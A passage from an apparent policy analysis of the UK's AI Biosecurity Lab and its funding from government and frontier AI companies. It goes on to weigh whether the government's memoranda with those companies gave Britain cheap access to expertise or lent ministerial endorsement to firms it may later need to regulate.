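On 24 October 2026 the government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit that will use AI to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. The memoranda had mostly stated intentions, and the lab is the clearest case of the government and the frontier companies committing resources to a joint project. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) gives the terms.

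| Contributor | What it is to provide | Stated value |
|---|---|---|
| UK government | Funding | £100 million |
| OpenAI | Computing and model credits, and trusted access to its most capable relevant models | £100 million |
| Anthropic | Model credits, trusted access and technical support | Up to £100 million |
| Google DeepMind | Research collaboration; "will look to provide" trusted access | None given |
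| Basecamp Research | Access to its biology models, and expertise | None given |

The government's headline figure of "up to £300mn" includes £100 million of its own money, which can pay for salaries, equipment and experiments. The companies are contributing credits and model access instead of cash (Stan, 2026, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*). A credit lets the laboratory use a model up to a certain value, at a price the company sets. Unused credits may cost the company almost nothing. The Cabinet Office did not say how long the credits would last.

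The access may be worth more than the credits. A laboratory studying biological threats might need a model with looser safeguards than the public versions, and ordinary customers cannot buy one. But the laboratory, like AISI, could be denied a model if Washington asked the companies to hold it back.

By the government's account, Google DeepMind has promised much less than OpenAI and Anthropic, although City AM's headline, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic back £100m UK AI biosecurity lab* (Koopman, 2026), lists the three together. The government's phrase for Google DeepMind, "will look to provide", is also weaker than the wording on AISI's access in Google DeepMind's memorandum. Basecamp Research, a British company that has none of the nine memoranda, "will provide" access to its models. The Cabinet Office did not mention the memoranda in the announcement, so there is no evidence that they led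 to the laboratory. They may have made discussions easier, since OpenAI and Anthropic had already worked with AISI on biological risks for two years.

The laboratory will have models from several developers, which gives some protection against lock-in. A less obvious weakness is that the published terms include no rules on conflicts of interest, though the government has yet to give details of the scientific advisory committee. The laboratory is to help the medicines regulator "inform the regulation of AI-designed medicines", and Google's parent company owns Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to design medicines.

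The laboratory was part of a package of about £600 million. 凤凰网's *英国拨款1亿英镑建AI生物安全实验室 OpenAI、Anthropic提供最高2亿英镑模型额度* (2026), a Chinese account of a Bloomberg report, lists £65 million for countermeasures against pathogens, £120 million more for AISI and £23 million more for the AI Economics Institute. Going by the Associated Press's figures, the money for AISI equals about two years of its budget. No company can withdraw this money, which can pay for staff and for research on open-weight models.

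### Cheap knowledge or borrowed authority

Supporters of the memoranda can argue that they let a middle-sized state buy knowledge cheaply. Britain could not build a frontier AI company for $80 million a year. For that sum, AISI has examined American models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic have fixed faults it found. If Narayan was right in August, only the United States had comparable access.

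This account fits AISI well but is less convincing for the memoranda. AISI already had tests that the companies found useful, and Microsoft agreed to much the same work without signing a memorandum. The memoranda require so little that even a small improvement in access would make them worthwhile, provided the ministers' endorsement had no downside.

Critics think the government gave something up by endorsing the companies, because it was lending its authority to suppliers it might later need to regulate. A hospital manager choosing between AI products may take a cabinet minister's signature as a sign that one of them is a safe choice, despite the disclaimer on procurement. Canadian officials said their government's interest helped Cohere's credibility abroad. Anthropic cited its arrangements with the British institute when it announced similar ones in Australia. The endorsement therefore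 plausibly has commercial value, but nobody has measured how much business it brings.

The memoranda's effect on regulation is harder to judge. Labour has not passed the binding law it promised in 2024, but it had already put growth first in January 2025, before the first memorandum. A government that wanted American investment and good relations with Trump had reasons to delay with or without a memorandum. Not all the companies are resisting legislation. White told Byrne's committee that Amodei had just published five principles for AI safety laws, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself. But a company can support regulation and still prefer rules it already meets.

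Britain might also get better terms by acting with other countries. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate, and that the UK should help them do so. A group of countries could offer companies a larger market and would be harder to ignore than a single testing institute.

The supporters' case is strongest for security research, where the state has received detailed findings about dangerous models. The critics have the better case on public services, where ministers gave endorsements of some value to the companies and got few defined products in return. The reply due in January will help test the concern that the partnerships have made ministers reluctant to regulate their partners. That argument will be much harder to make if ministers accept the committee's case for a legal power to obtain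 models.
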